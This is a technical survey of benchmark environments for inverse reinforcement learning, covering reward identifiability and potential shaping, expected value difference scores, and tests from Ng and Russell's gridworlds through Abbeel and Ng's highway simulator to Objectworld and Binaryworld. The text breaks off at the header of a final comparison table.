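# Test environments for inverse reinforcement learning, from gridworlds and Objectworld to MuJoCo, Atari and D4RL

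## What a test environment for inverse reinforcement learning measures

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of finding a goal that would explain an agent's recorded behaviour. An IRL algorithm takes in recorded decisions and returns a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation and action so that the recorded behaviour earns the highest possible total. Economists have studied almost the same problem since the 1980s under the name dynamic discrete choice. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the standard models of the two fields coincide when their assumptions about noise match. Kang's examples include workers choosing between job offers, physicians deciding on treatments and pilots flying helicopters.

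Nobody can look up the true reward in any of those cases, so nobody can check the algorithm's answer against it. Researchers therefore compare IRL algorithms mostly in simulated environments, where they write the reward themselves, hide it from the algorithm, and use it afterwards to score the result.

A simpler approach is to copy the expert's actions without learning a reward, which researchers call behavioural cloning. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the usual argument for learning a reward instead, which is that a reward describes preferences compactly and stays useful when another agent faces a slightly different problem.

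### Rewards, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning (RL), the forward version of the problem, the reward is known and the task is to find behaviour that earns a lot of it. The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state (or a distribution over starting states), the dynamics, a reward function and a discount factor. The dynamics give the probability of each next state, and "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

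A corridor of five cells can show all of this. The cells are numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, and cell 5 carries a marker. The agent starts in cell 1 and chooses left or right at each step, staying where it is if a wall blocks the move. The reward is +1 for every step the agent spends on the marked cell and 0 for every other step. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the process never ends.

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γᵗ. The value of a policy is its expected return, and an optimal policy has the highest value. In the corridor, the optimal policy is to always press right. The agent reaches cell 5 after four moves and collects a reward of 1 per step from then on, so the value is 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + … = 0.9⁴/0.1 ≈ 6.56.

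### Why demonstrations never fix one reward

The inverse problem starts from the same process with the reward removed. The learner instead receives demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published some of the first algorithms for the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They highlighted a problem they called degeneracy, in which the observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions.

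The set of rewards that make the demonstrated policy optimal always includes the zero reward, because every policy earns the same return under it. Multiplying a reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

Potential shaping is less obvious. Choose any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, and define a new reward

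r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Along any run the added terms cancel in pairs: the γΦ(s′) of one step offsets the −Φ(s) of the next after discounting. Only −Φ of the starting state survives, and no policy can influence that. Take Φ to be the cell number in the corridor. Pressing right now pays 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 in cells 1 to 4 and 0.5 in cell 5, while pressing left from cell 2 costs 1.1. This table looks nothing like "+1 on the marked cell", yet the best policy is still to press right, and its value is 5.56, exactly Φ(1) = 1 less than before.

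In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) treat two rewards as equivalent when positive scaling and potential shaping turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies for any starting state and any dynamics. Any other addition to a reward changes the optimal policies for some reward and some dynamics. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) traced several known bugs in hand-made bonuses to such additions. In one case from 1998, an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle earned a bonus for progress towards its goal, and it rode in a loop to collect the bonus repeatedly.

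Reward recovery, then, can only mean finding a reward that is equivalent to the true one. Demonstrations from a single environment are often not enough even for that. Suppose an algorithm is given the corridor expert's demonstrations and returns a reward of +1 for every press of the right button, including presses against the wall. The best policy is still to always press right, but scaling and shaping the true reward cannot produce this one. Pressing left in cell 1 gives a reward of 0 and leaves the agent in place, so Φ(1) must be 0. Pressing right there gives 1, so Φ(2) must be 1.11. Pressing left in cell 2 would then have to give −1.11, but the learned reward there is 0.

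(The wall matters. If only real changes of position counted, the best policy under the learned reward would be to walk to cell 5 and then step back and forth, like the cyclist. Its value under the true reward is 3.45.)

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes the set of all rewards consistent with a given optimal policy, which includes more than scaled and shaped versions of the true reward. A reward belongs to the set if some function Ψ over states can serve as its value function. This means that the reward plus γΨ(s′) equals Ψ(s) for every action that is optimal under the true reward, and is less than Ψ(s) for every other action. For the reward "+1 for every move right" with γ = 0.9, setting Ψ = 10 in every cell works, since moving right gives 1 + 9 = 10 and moving left gives 0 + 9 = 9.

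An expert who makes mistakes reveals more about its reward than one who always acts optimally. Many algorithms assume that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, so errors that lose more value are rarer. Skalse and colleagues call one common version of this assumption Boltzmann-rational. With its noise parameter set to 1, the corridor expert under the true reward presses left 34% of the time in cell 1, where the error loses little value, and 15% of the time in cell 4. If the reward were instead +1 for every move right, the error would lose the same value everywhere, and the rate would be 27% in all five cells. With enough data, an algorithm can tell these two rewards apart. It can also rule out the zero reward, under which the expert would press left and right equally often in every cell. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the general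 point that constant rewards cannot explain all behaviour under such models.

The shaping ambiguity remains even for this kind of noisy expert. Kang proves that the expert's behaviour identifies the reward "only up to a state-dependent potential", however much data there is. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to continuous states and actions, and shows that the reward can also take any value in places that the expert reaches with probability zero.

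Every IRL algorithm needs a rule for choosing among rewards that fit the observed behavior equally well. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that separate the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) describes the maximum-entropy approach as picking the least committal reward consistent with the data. A test score measures the combined effect of this rule and the rest of the algorithm.

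### The parts of a test and its score

Every test environment for IRL has the same five parts, and a designer has to settle each of them.

| Part | What the designer settles | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | How actions change the state | One cell left or right; walls stop the agent |
| Ground-truth reward | The rule that the learner never receives | +1 per step on the marked cell |
| Source of demonstrations | Who or what produces the behaviour | An optimal policy computed from the true reward |
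| Features or observations | What the learner can see | Cell number, marker, action |
| Score | How to grade the learned reward | Value lost under the true reward |

Demonstrations usually come from a synthetic expert, a policy that a planner or an RL algorithm derives from the ground-truth reward. Some designers deliberately add noise, and others record people. The features determine which rewards a learner can express. For instance, Abbeel and Ng assumed in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the reward is a weighted sum of features known in advance.

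Most work on small environments scores a learned reward by its expected value difference (EVD). *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes* (Levine, Popović and Koltun, 2011), which used EVD on Objectworld grids, finds the optimal deterministic policy for the learned reward, measures that policy's value under the true reward, and subtracts the result from the value of the truly optimal policy. An EVD of 0 means that acting on the learned reward loses no value under the true reward. In the corridor, "+1 for every move right" has an EVD of 6.56 − 6.56 = 0.

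On larger tasks, where nobody can compute the optimal value, researchers usually report a normalised score instead:

normalised score = (return − random return) / (expert return − random return),

often multiplied by 100. A random policy gets 0 and the expert gets 1, which makes tasks with different reward scales comparable. An agent that presses the two corridor buttons at random earns 0.95 on average. An agent that never reaches the marker earns 0, for a normalised score of −0.17.

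Both measures evaluate a policy, so they evaluate the reward only indirectly. Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and point to two kinds of error. A false negative occurs when the learned reward is right but the RL algorithm fails to optimise it, which can happen on a simulated robot but not on a grid small enough for exact planning. A false positive occurs when a wrong reward happens to produce the right behaviour in the one environment tested.

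### Four questions for any test environment

Moving the marker shows that the corridor score of 0 is a false positive. With the marker in cell 1 and the agent starting in cell 5, the ground-truth reward is still +1 per step on the marked cell, and the optimal value is still 6.56. Under the learned reward, the agent presses right against the wall forever and earns nothing, so the EVD is now 6.56. If the learner had recovered "+1 on the marked cell", or any scaled or shaped version of it, the EVD would still be 0.

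How much a good score shows about the learned reward depends on whether the true reward is known, whether a trivial reward would also score well, whether anyone tests the learned reward in a changed environment, and whether there is room for methods to score below the maximum.

Expected value difference (EVD) can be computed only if the true reward is known. When people are recorded doing a simulated task, the simulator has a reward, but the people may not have been maximising it. A synthetic expert removes that doubt, but its behaviour may fit the algorithm's assumptions far better than human behaviour would. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational.

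A trivial reward, such as zero or the same constant everywhere, contains no information about the task but can still score well. With a zero reward in the corridor, all actions tie, so the score depends on how the planner breaks ties. Random choice yields a value of 0.95, while a planner that happens to list "right" first yields 6.56, a perfect score.

Episode endings can have the same effect without any luck. If pressing left ended the episode, a constant reward of +1 per step would make pressing right the best policy, because only pressing right continues the episode, and the EVD would be 0 again. In a process that never ends, adding a constant is harmless because it amounts to potential shaping with the same potential in every state. When episodes can end, a constant can change the best policy, so Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states. A wrong-reward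 control checks for such effects directly by running the same pipeline with a zero, random or negated reward and measuring how far the score falls.

A transfer test evaluates a learned reward in a changed environment. The reversed corridor is one such test, and it can reveal errors other than a reward for pressing right. A learner that sees only cell numbers might return "+1 in cell 5", which is exactly correct where it was learned but useless after the marker moves. For this reason, Levine and colleagues ran transfer tests on new random grids, where they expected algorithms that had picked up the wrong features to do poorly even if they did well in training.

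A learned reward can be wrong about states the expert had no reason to visit. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst of the three. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for rewards that depend on the next state, data from the first environment put essentially no constraint on the reward in the second if the dynamics change in enough places. A transfer test then partly measures the algorithm's built-in preferences among rewards, which a designer may want to know, rather than what it learned from the demonstrations.

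A benchmark can rank methods only if some of them score below the maximum. In the original corridor, behavioural cloning needs just five state-action pairs, one per cell, to reach the top score of 6.56. Any sensible IRL method also reaches it, so the corridor cannot rank them. Such a benchmark is called saturated. The same problem has occurred in offline RL, where an algorithm must learn from a fixed dataset without acting in the environment. *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) cites earlier work which found that the datasets then in use could not separate simple baselines from newly proposed algorithms.

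## 2000 to 2010: gridworlds, mountain car and a driving simulator

In 2000, Ng and Russell tested their algorithms on three problems small enough to plot the learned reward and compare it with the true one. The first is a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts in the lower-left square, and the episode ends when it reaches the upper-right square. It can move in the four compass directions, but 30% of the time it moves in a random direction instead. Shaz-5 re-implemented the three tests on GitHub as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*. Shaz-5 describes the aim as recovering the reward from a known policy and known dynamics, and judges the result a close approximation of the true reward.

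### How a small grid gives back its reward

Many rewards fit any policy, so a close match on this grid needs explaining. Ng and Russell treated the reward of each state as an unknown in a linear programme (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints). The constraints require the expert's action to be at least as good as every other action in every state, and they keep each reward between fixed limits. The programme maximises the sum, over all states, of the gap in value between the expert's action and the next best one, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty favours rewards that are zero in almost every state. Parr's lecture slides, *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), present both the limits and the penalty.

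In the five-cell corridor, with rewards limited to between −1 and 1 and no penalty (λ = 0), the programme returns −1 in cells 1 to 4 and +1 in cell 5. This is the true reward doubled, minus 1, which has the same optimal policies as the true reward because the process never ends. For any λ between about 1.8 and 6.2, the programme returns exactly the true reward, 0 in cells 1 to 4 and +1 in cell 5. Above about 6.2, the penalty outweighs the rest of the objective and the programme returns zero everywhere.

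The exact match in the middle range depends on the designer putting the reward in a single cell. If the true reward were 0.5 in cell 4 and 1 in cell 5, the expert would still always press right, so the programme would receive the same input and return the same answer, which would now be wrong. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that Ng and Russell's grid also has only one rewarded state. A larger penalty gives a simpler learned reward there too. Ng and Russell's first test therefore shows that the method works when the true reward is as sparse as the method assumes.

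### Mountain car and sampled trajectories

The second problem, mountain car, has infinitely many states. A car in a valley has an engine too weak to drive it straight up the hill, so it has to roll back and forth to build up speed. The state is the car's position and velocity, the actions are to accelerate left, accelerate right or coast, and the true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal.

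Mountain car has continuous states, so a table with one reward per state is impossible. Ng and Russell wrote the reward as a weighted sum of 26 evenly spaced Gaussian bumps along the position axis, and the algorithm had to find the weights. There may be no weights that make the expert's action the best one in every state, so they turned the constraints into a penalty that counts each violation double. Because the bumps depend only on position, choosing them ruled out many wrong answers in advance, including any reward for speed, even if speed would explain the driving equally well.

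In the third problem, a continuous version of the grid, the learner gets sampled trajectories instead of a complete policy. Parr's slides describe the usual approach when no model is available, Monte Carlo estimation, which averages the total discounted reward over the sampled runs. Since the reward is a weighted sum of bumps, the learner only has to average each bump's discounted total over the expert's runs once. It can then compute the expert's value under any weights as the weighted sum of those averages.

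### Matching the expert's features

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the same linearity to drop the requirement of finding the right weights. They assume that the true reward is R(s) = w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a list of k known features of the state, each between 0 and 1, and w is an unknown list of weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. The value of a policy π is then

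E[Σ γᵗ w·φ(sₜ)] = w·μ(π), where μ(π) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ)].

The vector μ(π) contains the policy's feature expectations, meaning the discounted total of each feature that the policy can expect to collect. It does not depend on w. Let μ_E be the expert's vector, and suppose some policy π has feature expectations within a distance ε of it. The difference between the two values is

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ 1·ε.

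The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because ‖w‖₂ is at most the sum of the absolute weights. Therefore, a policy that matches the expert's features to within ε has a value within ε of the expert's for any w.

In the corridor, with one feature per cell, the expert's feature expectations are (1, 0.9, 0.81, 0.729, 6.561). Any policy with the same feature expectations earns 6.56 under the true reward. It also matches the expert's return under a reward of +1 for staying in cell 1, which is 1 out of a possible 10. The guarantee covers rewards that the expert is plainly not pursuing, so matching the expert's feature expectations gives no reason to prefer one w over another. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly".

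The algorithm starts with a random policy and computes its feature expectations. It then finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, and adds it to the collection. It stops when the margin is ε or less. The designer can then inspect the collected policies and choose one, or mix them at random so that the mixture's feature expectations are as close as possible to the expert's.

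A simpler variant, the projection method, sets the new weights equal to the difference between μ_E and the closest point reached so far. As the match improves, this difference shrinks, and its direction depends on whichever features are still slightly mismatched. The last weights the algorithm produces may therefore have little to do with what the expert wanted. The policies in a mixture are also optimal for different weights, and the mixture itself need not be optimal for any of them.

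### A grid of 16,384 cells

Abbeel and Ng's gridworld has 128 by 128 cells and four compass moves, again with a 30% chance that a random move replaces the chosen one. They divided the grid into 64 regions of 16 by 16 cells, called macrocells, and gave the learner one feature per region. Each region had a 10% chance of receiving a random positive weight and otherwise had a weight of zero, so a typical map had about six rewarded regions. The expert followed the optimal policy for the hidden weights, with a discount factor of 0.99.

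When the learner had the expert's exact feature expectations, the two versions of the algorithm converged at similar speeds over 40 runs, with the projection method slightly faster. A second experiment estimated the feature expectations from sampled trajectories and compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the expert. The first repeated the expert's action in any cell where it had seen the expert and acted at random elsewhere. The other two used a single rule for each region. One drew actions in the proportions in which the expert took them there, and the other always took the expert's most common action.

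Abbeel and Ng's algorithm came close to the expert's performance with only a few trajectories, far fewer than the other methods needed. The two region-based copies never reached that level, because one rule per region cannot describe the best route. The algorithm needed even fewer trajectories when it was given the regions with non-zero rewards in advance.

Abbeel and Ng prove that m trajectories are enough if m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2k/δ), where k is the number of features, ε is the permitted loss, γ is the discount factor and δ is the allowed probability of failure. With 64 features, γ = 0.99, a 5% chance of failure and a permitted loss of 10 out of a largest possible value of 100, the formula gives about 100,000 trajectories. The experiment showed that far fewer are enough on this grid.

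The comparison with copying was uneven. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm planned with an exact solver and the true dynamics, while the copying methods had only the demonstrations. It also received features that matched the layout of the reward exactly, which reduced the number of unknowns from 16,384 to 64. The reported score was the value of the best policy in the collection, and identifying that policy requires the hidden reward. A user without that reward would have to inspect the policies or use the mixture. The experiment supports the claim that, given the dynamics and the right features, matching features takes much less data than copying actions, but it did not evaluate the learned reward weights.

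Planning on these small grids was exact, so planning error could not cause a bad score. The designer could also map the learned and true weights side by side, with one colour per region. Abbeel and Ng did not need such a map for their claim, but anyone interested in the reward itself would. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir treated learning the reward and learning the policy as separate tasks, and gave preference elicitation as a case where the reward is the goal. Their method returns a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single reward.

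### Five ways to drive

Abbeel and Ng's second test has no ground-truth reward. They wrote a highway simulator where the learner's car travels at 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic. The car can steer into one of three lanes or drive off the road on the left or the right, which makes five actions. Since its speed is fixed, it sometimes has to leave the road to avoid a crash. The simulator gives the learner 15 features. Five indicate the lane or verge, and ten give the distance in car lengths to the nearest car in the same lane, with zero meaning a collision.

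One of the two authors demonstrated each of five driving styles for two minutes, giving a single trajectory of 1,200 samples per style. The algorithm ran for 30 iterations, and the authors chose a policy from the results by inspection. The collision figures in the table are roughly the share of time the car spends hitting another car.

| Style | Instruction to the driver | Collisions, human driver | Collisions, learned policy | Learned weight on collisions |
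|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Avoid collisions; prefer lanes further right | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.077 |
| Nasty | Hit as many cars as possible | 0.117 | 0.133 | +0.234 |
| Right lane nice | Keep right; leave the road to avoid cars | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.106 |
| Right lane nasty | Drive off the road on the right; return to hit cars | 0.060 | 0.057 | +0.108 |
| Middle lane | Stay in the middle lane; ignore other cars | 0.060 | 0.054 | +0.009 |

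The last two rows are the best evidence in the experiment that the learned weights can reflect a driver's intent. The two human drivers collided equally often, but one was aiming for the cars and the other did not try to avoid them. The weight on collisions is more than ten times larger for the driver who was aiming for the cars. Abbeel and Ng remark that the weights generally make intuitive sense, but that their theory guarantees nothing about them.

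Other weights are harder to defend. The middle-lane driver's instructions did not distinguish the left lane from the right, but the learned reward penalises the right lane almost twice as heavily (−0.51 against −0.28). Without a true reward, nobody can say how much such an error matters. The numerical check compared the human's feature expectations with the learned policy's, which the algorithm is designed to match. The rest of the evidence is videos in which the learned policy drives recognisably like the human.

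Highway driving became a popular test, but researchers did not settle on a shared version of it. In *Designed for Flexibility*, a 2017 poster, Gologorsky complains that IRL researchers kept building their own toy highways to suit their own projects, and shows three of them side by side. Each had its own cars, actions and features, so results on one were hard to compare with results on another.

### When nobody picks out the right features

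In all of these tests, the designers chose features that suited the reward. Levine, Popović and Koltun did not assume such features were available in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2010). Their algorithm, FIRL, takes a large collection of simple component features, many of which may be irrelevant. It builds new features by joining components with logical operators, keeps those relevant to the expert's behaviour, and returns them with a reward. Using these features, the reward can be transferred to any new environment where the components still make sense.

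Combinations of features matter because the feature-matching bound holds only for rewards that are linear in the given features. Suppose a driver spends half the time in the right lane and half the time speeding, and the true reward penalises doing both at once. A policy can match both proportions whether it speeds in the right lane half the time or never. Adding "speeding in the right lane" as a feature makes the reward linear, so the bound applies.

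Levine and colleagues tested FIRL on a simulated highway with a "lawful" and an "outlaw" driver, where good driving depends on combinations of speed, lane and nearby police cars. They compared it with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, with maximum margin planning (MMP), a 2006 method that learns a weighted sum of the given features, and with MMPBoost, which adds new features to MMP by training classifiers. The results for the lawful driver are on their web page for the paper.

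| Policy | Actions mispredicted | Distance from expert's feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.0% | 0.000 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started from one relevant speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMP | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

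Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed only a few trajectories in its original gridworld test, but on the highway it did little better than a random policy. The gridworld learner received exactly the right 64 features, while the highway learner received many distractor features and faced a reward that depends on combinations of features. The paper attributes MMP's failure to the distractors as well.

The choice of score also affected how the methods compared. MMP mispredicted only about four percentage points more actions than FIRL, although its car soon slowed to a speed of about 1 and stayed there. The version of MMPBoost that started from a speed feature matched the lawful expert's average speed to three decimal places, but in its video the car sometimes speeds in the right lane, which the lawful expert avoids. Of the three measures, the feature distance separates FIRL from the rest most clearly,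 but it too measures only behaviour, not the reward.

In the videos, every policy drives on a stretch of highway that the learner did not train on, a transfer test that the 2004 experiments lacked. Abbeel and Ng's bound gives no guarantee on this new stretch, because it applies only to the environment in which the learner matched the expert.

A year later, Levine and colleagues themselves identified two restrictions of FIRL. It accepts only discrete features and assumes that the expert acts optimally.

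## From 2011: Objectworld and rewards that are not linear in the features

In 2011, Levine and colleagues introduced Gaussian-process IRL (GPIRL) to remove both of FIRL's restrictions. They tested it on Objectworld, a new gridworld whose reward cannot be written as a weighted sum of its features. Researchers were still using Objectworld in October 2026.

### How Objectworld is built

An Objectworld is a grid of N by N cells. The 2011 experiments used N = 32, which gives 1,024 cells. The agent can step in any of the four directions or stay in place, and each action has a 30% chance of moving it in a different random direction. Objects lie in random cells, and each has an inner and an outer colour from a set of C colours.

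Only outer colours 1 and 2 affect the reward, while the inner colours and any other outer colours are distractors. A cell has a positive reward if it is within 3 cells of an object with outer colour 1 and within 2 cells of an object with outer colour 2. If only the first condition holds, the reward is negative, and otherwise it is zero. Later papers set these values to +1, −1 and 0.

The learner receives distances to objects instead of a picture of the grid. In the continuous version, each cell has 2C features, the Euclidean distances to the nearest object of each inner and each outer colour. In the discrete version, each cell has 2CN binary features, which indicate whether each of those distances is less than 1, less than 2, and so on up to N. On a 32 by 32 grid, each cell has 128 binary features with 2 colours and 768 with 12.

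The demonstrations are eight-step paths from a synthetic expert that follows the maximum-entropy model. The expert takes action a in state s with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), where Q(s, a) is the reward in s plus the discounted value of what follows, and V(s) = log Σ exp Q(s, a), summed over the five actions. Like the noisy corridor expert, it rarely makes mistakes that lose much reward.

Levine and colleagues computed the EVD of each learned reward on the grid where the algorithm learned it, and again on four new random grids with the same N and C. They repeated each test eight times with different random grids. (Their conference poster gives ten transfer grids instead of four.)

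### Why no weighted sum of the features fits

Let x₁ be 1 if a cell is within 3 cells of outer colour 1 and 0 otherwise, and let x₂ be 1 if it is within 2 cells of outer colour 2. Write r(x₁, x₂) for the reward. The true values are

r(0,0) = 0, r(1,0) = −1, r(0,1) = 0, r(1,1) = +1.

A weighted sum of features adds up separate contributions from each distance. If the distractors stay the same, moving close to colour 1 must therefore change the reward by the same amount whether or not colour 2 is nearby:

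r(1,1) − r(0,1) = r(1,0) − r(0,0).

Under the true reward, the left side is +1 and the right side is −1. A weighted sum with the correct values in the first three cases must give r(1,1) = −1, but the true value is +1. Multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not make the two sides equal.

The same equation limits how close a weighted sum can get to the true reward. The quantity r(1,1) − r(1,0) − r(0,1) + r(0,0) is 2 for the true reward and 0 for every weighted sum. The sizes of the four errors must therefore add up to at least 2, so at least one error is 0.5 or more. The only weighted sum that keeps all four errors to 0.5 gives 0.5 to every cell near colour 2 and −0.5 to every other cell, so the closest linear reward ignores colour 1.

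### Gaussian-process IRL against its rivals

GPIRL assumes that cells with similar features have similar rewards. It does this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which a formula called the kernel determines how closely any two outputs are related. The basic kernel in GPIRL is

k(xᵢ, xⱼ) = β exp(−½ Σ λₖ (xᵢₖ − xⱼₖ)²),

where xᵢₖ is the value of feature k in cell i, β sets the overall size of the variation, and λₖ is a learned weight for feature k. If λₖ is close to zero, feature k has almost no effect on the reward, so GPIRL can learn to ignore the distractors.

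The algorithm keeps a limited set of points in feature space, mostly the features of cells that the demonstrations visited, and estimates a reward value at each. The Gaussian process fills in the reward everywhere else, including in new grids. GPIRL chooses the values and the weights by maximising the sum of the log-probability of the demonstrations under the maximum-entropy model and the log-probability of the reward under the Gaussian process. The second term favours simple functions. The objective can have several local peaks, so Levine and colleagues restarted the search from random points when they used a more flexible kernel for the continuous features.

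Levine, Popović and Koltun compared GPIRL with FIRL, with maximum-entropy IRL (MaxEnt), and with a variant of MaxEnt that favours sparse weights. MaxEnt uses the same model of the expert as GPIRL but a reward that is linear in the features. Abbeel and Ng's projection method and four other margin-based algorithms did consistently worse, so their results appear only in the supplement.

With 16 or more demonstrations, GPIRL's rewards performed as well as the true reward on 32 by 32 grids with two colours. Sixteen demonstrations contain only 128 state-action pairs, while the grid has 1,024 cells. With 32 demonstrations per grid, GPIRL still performed this well as the number of colours rose from 2 to 12. MaxEnt and FIRL improved with more data but stayed behind. MaxEnt did even worse with continuous features, and FIRL could not run on them.

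The two weaker methods probably failed for different reasons. MaxEnt can handle a noisy expert but cannot represent the reward rule. FIRL can represent the rule, but it cannot allow for the expert's errors and, according to Levine and colleagues, learned an overly complex reward under which those errors would have been optimal. Objectworld therefore tests whether a method can represent the rule and handle a noisy expert, and GPIRL was designed to do both.

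Levine and colleagues acknowledge they "intentionally" chose experiments that would be hard for algorithms with linear rewards. They expect MaxEnt to perform about as well as GPIRL if good features for a linear reward are already known. The Objectworld results are good evidence that GPIRL can learn a reward with this kind of interaction, but they cannot show how often real tasks have such a reward.

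### The "police" highway task

Levine and colleagues also built a three-lane highway, modelled on their own 2010 simulator and on Abbeel and Ng's. The other vehicles are civilian or police cars and motorcycles, all moving at the same constant speed, and the agent can drive up to four times as fast. The features give the agent's speed and lane, and its distance to the nearest vehicle of each kind ahead and behind.

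The driver should go as fast as possible, but no faster than double the speed of traffic within two car lengths of a police vehicle. Driving at three times the speed of traffic is good on an open road and bad near the police. As in Objectworld, a weighted sum of features fails here because it must give the extra speed the same value in both situations.

The highway was 64 car lengths long, and the algorithms received between 2 and 64 synthetic demonstrations of 32 steps each. With discrete features, GPIRL was only modestly better than the other methods on the highway where they had learned, but far better on new highways. Levine and colleagues conclude that the other methods had learned a reasonable reward but expressed it in terms of the wrong features.

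Suppose, for example, that every police vehicle on the training highway happens to be a motorcycle. An agent that slows down near motorcycles will drive perfectly there, so the EVD on that highway cannot distinguish its reward from the right one. On a new highway with police cars and civilian motorcycles, the same agent will speed past the police cars and brake needlessly near the civilian motorcycles. Levine and colleagues found similar results with a second rule, which forbade speeding in the rightmost lane.

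They also collected between 2 and 16 demonstrations from people driving in the simulator. GPIRL again came closest to the true policy and scored about as well as it had with the synthetic expert. They took this as a sign that the maximum-entropy model describes human error reasonably well. That inference depends on how they scored the human data. On their poster, they measure the EVD for human drivers against the noisy policy under the true reward, which earns less than the optimal policy, so the EVD is smaller. If the paper's charts for human drivers use the same reference, the scores for human and synthetic experts are not directly comparable.

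### Binaryworld and deeper models

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network, a method they call DeepIRL. The network takes in a cell's features and outputs its reward. Each training step has four parts:

1. The network computes a reward for every cell.
2. A planner finds the maximum-entropy policy for that reward, using the known dynamics.
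3. The algorithm counts how often this policy would visit each cell and subtracts the result from the expert's own visit counts.
4. It passes the difference back through the network, which raises the reward of cells that the expert visited more often than the policy did.

The computation needed to look up a reward grows with the number of demonstrations in GPIRL, but not in DeepIRL's network. On a 32 by 32 Objectworld, DeepIRL matched GPIRL but needed more demonstrations to do so. DeepIRL also overfit slightly more as the number of distractors grew.

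Wulfmeier and colleagues then introduced a second environment, Binaryworld, where each cell is randomly blue or red. The features of a cell are the nine colours in the 3 by 3 block around it. The reward is positive if exactly four of the nine are blue, negative if exactly five are blue, and zero otherwise. Of the 512 possible blocks, 126 have a positive reward, 126 have a negative reward and 260 have a reward of zero.

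Binaryworld is hard to fit with a linear reward, which changes by the same amount whenever a particular neighbour turns from red to blue. The true reward is +1 for four blue cells and −1 for five, so it rises by 1 when the number of blue cells goes from three to four, falls by 2 from four to five, and rises by 1 from five to six.

It is also hard for GPIRL, whose kernel is built on the assumption that similar features have similar rewards. A block with four blue cells and a block with five can differ in a single cell and have opposite rewards, while two blocks with four blue cells can differ in eight of their nine cells and have the same reward. GPIRL gave the right reward to some of the blocks in the demonstrations, but its rewards for new blocks were inaccurate and too smooth. A later relative of FIRL, which builds features by logical conjunction, also did poorly because it would need a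 separate conjunction for each of the 512 blocks. DeepIRL reconstructed the reward map accurately from 128 demonstrations.

Jin, Damianou and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process*, fixed the problem differently, by putting an extra Gaussian-process layer in front of GPIRL's. Their model first learns new features and then assigns rewards to them. In Binaryworld, blocks with different rewards are mixed together in the original features but form separate clusters in the learned ones. Both their method and GPIRL had a satisfactory EVD on the training grid, but theirs was significantly better on new grids. They did not compare it with DeepIRL, the other 2015 solution to Binaryworld.

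Objectworld and Binaryworld each first appeared in a paper that also introduced a method that could solve them, and each had a reward that earlier methods could not represent. Success on either one shows that a method can represent a certain kind of reward, but how methods rank on them is weak evidence of how they would rank on tasks not designed with a particular method in mind.

### Why scores from different papers do not compare

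Levine and colleagues published their MATLAB code as a framework for others to extend, and Jin and colleagues used it to run all the competing algorithms. Objectworld therefore had a common starting point, unlike the toy highways that Gologorsky complained about, though researchers still changed the environment.

*Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, 2019) uses a much smaller grid to test a method that returns a probability distribution over rewards. Ju chose Objectworld over control tasks such as mountain car because a heat map can show the whole reward. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rusu, Praturu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the large grid. Its reward falls as a cell's features get farther from a learned point, with distance measured in curved, hyperbolic space.

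| Work | Grid | Objects | Condition for a positive reward | Source of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
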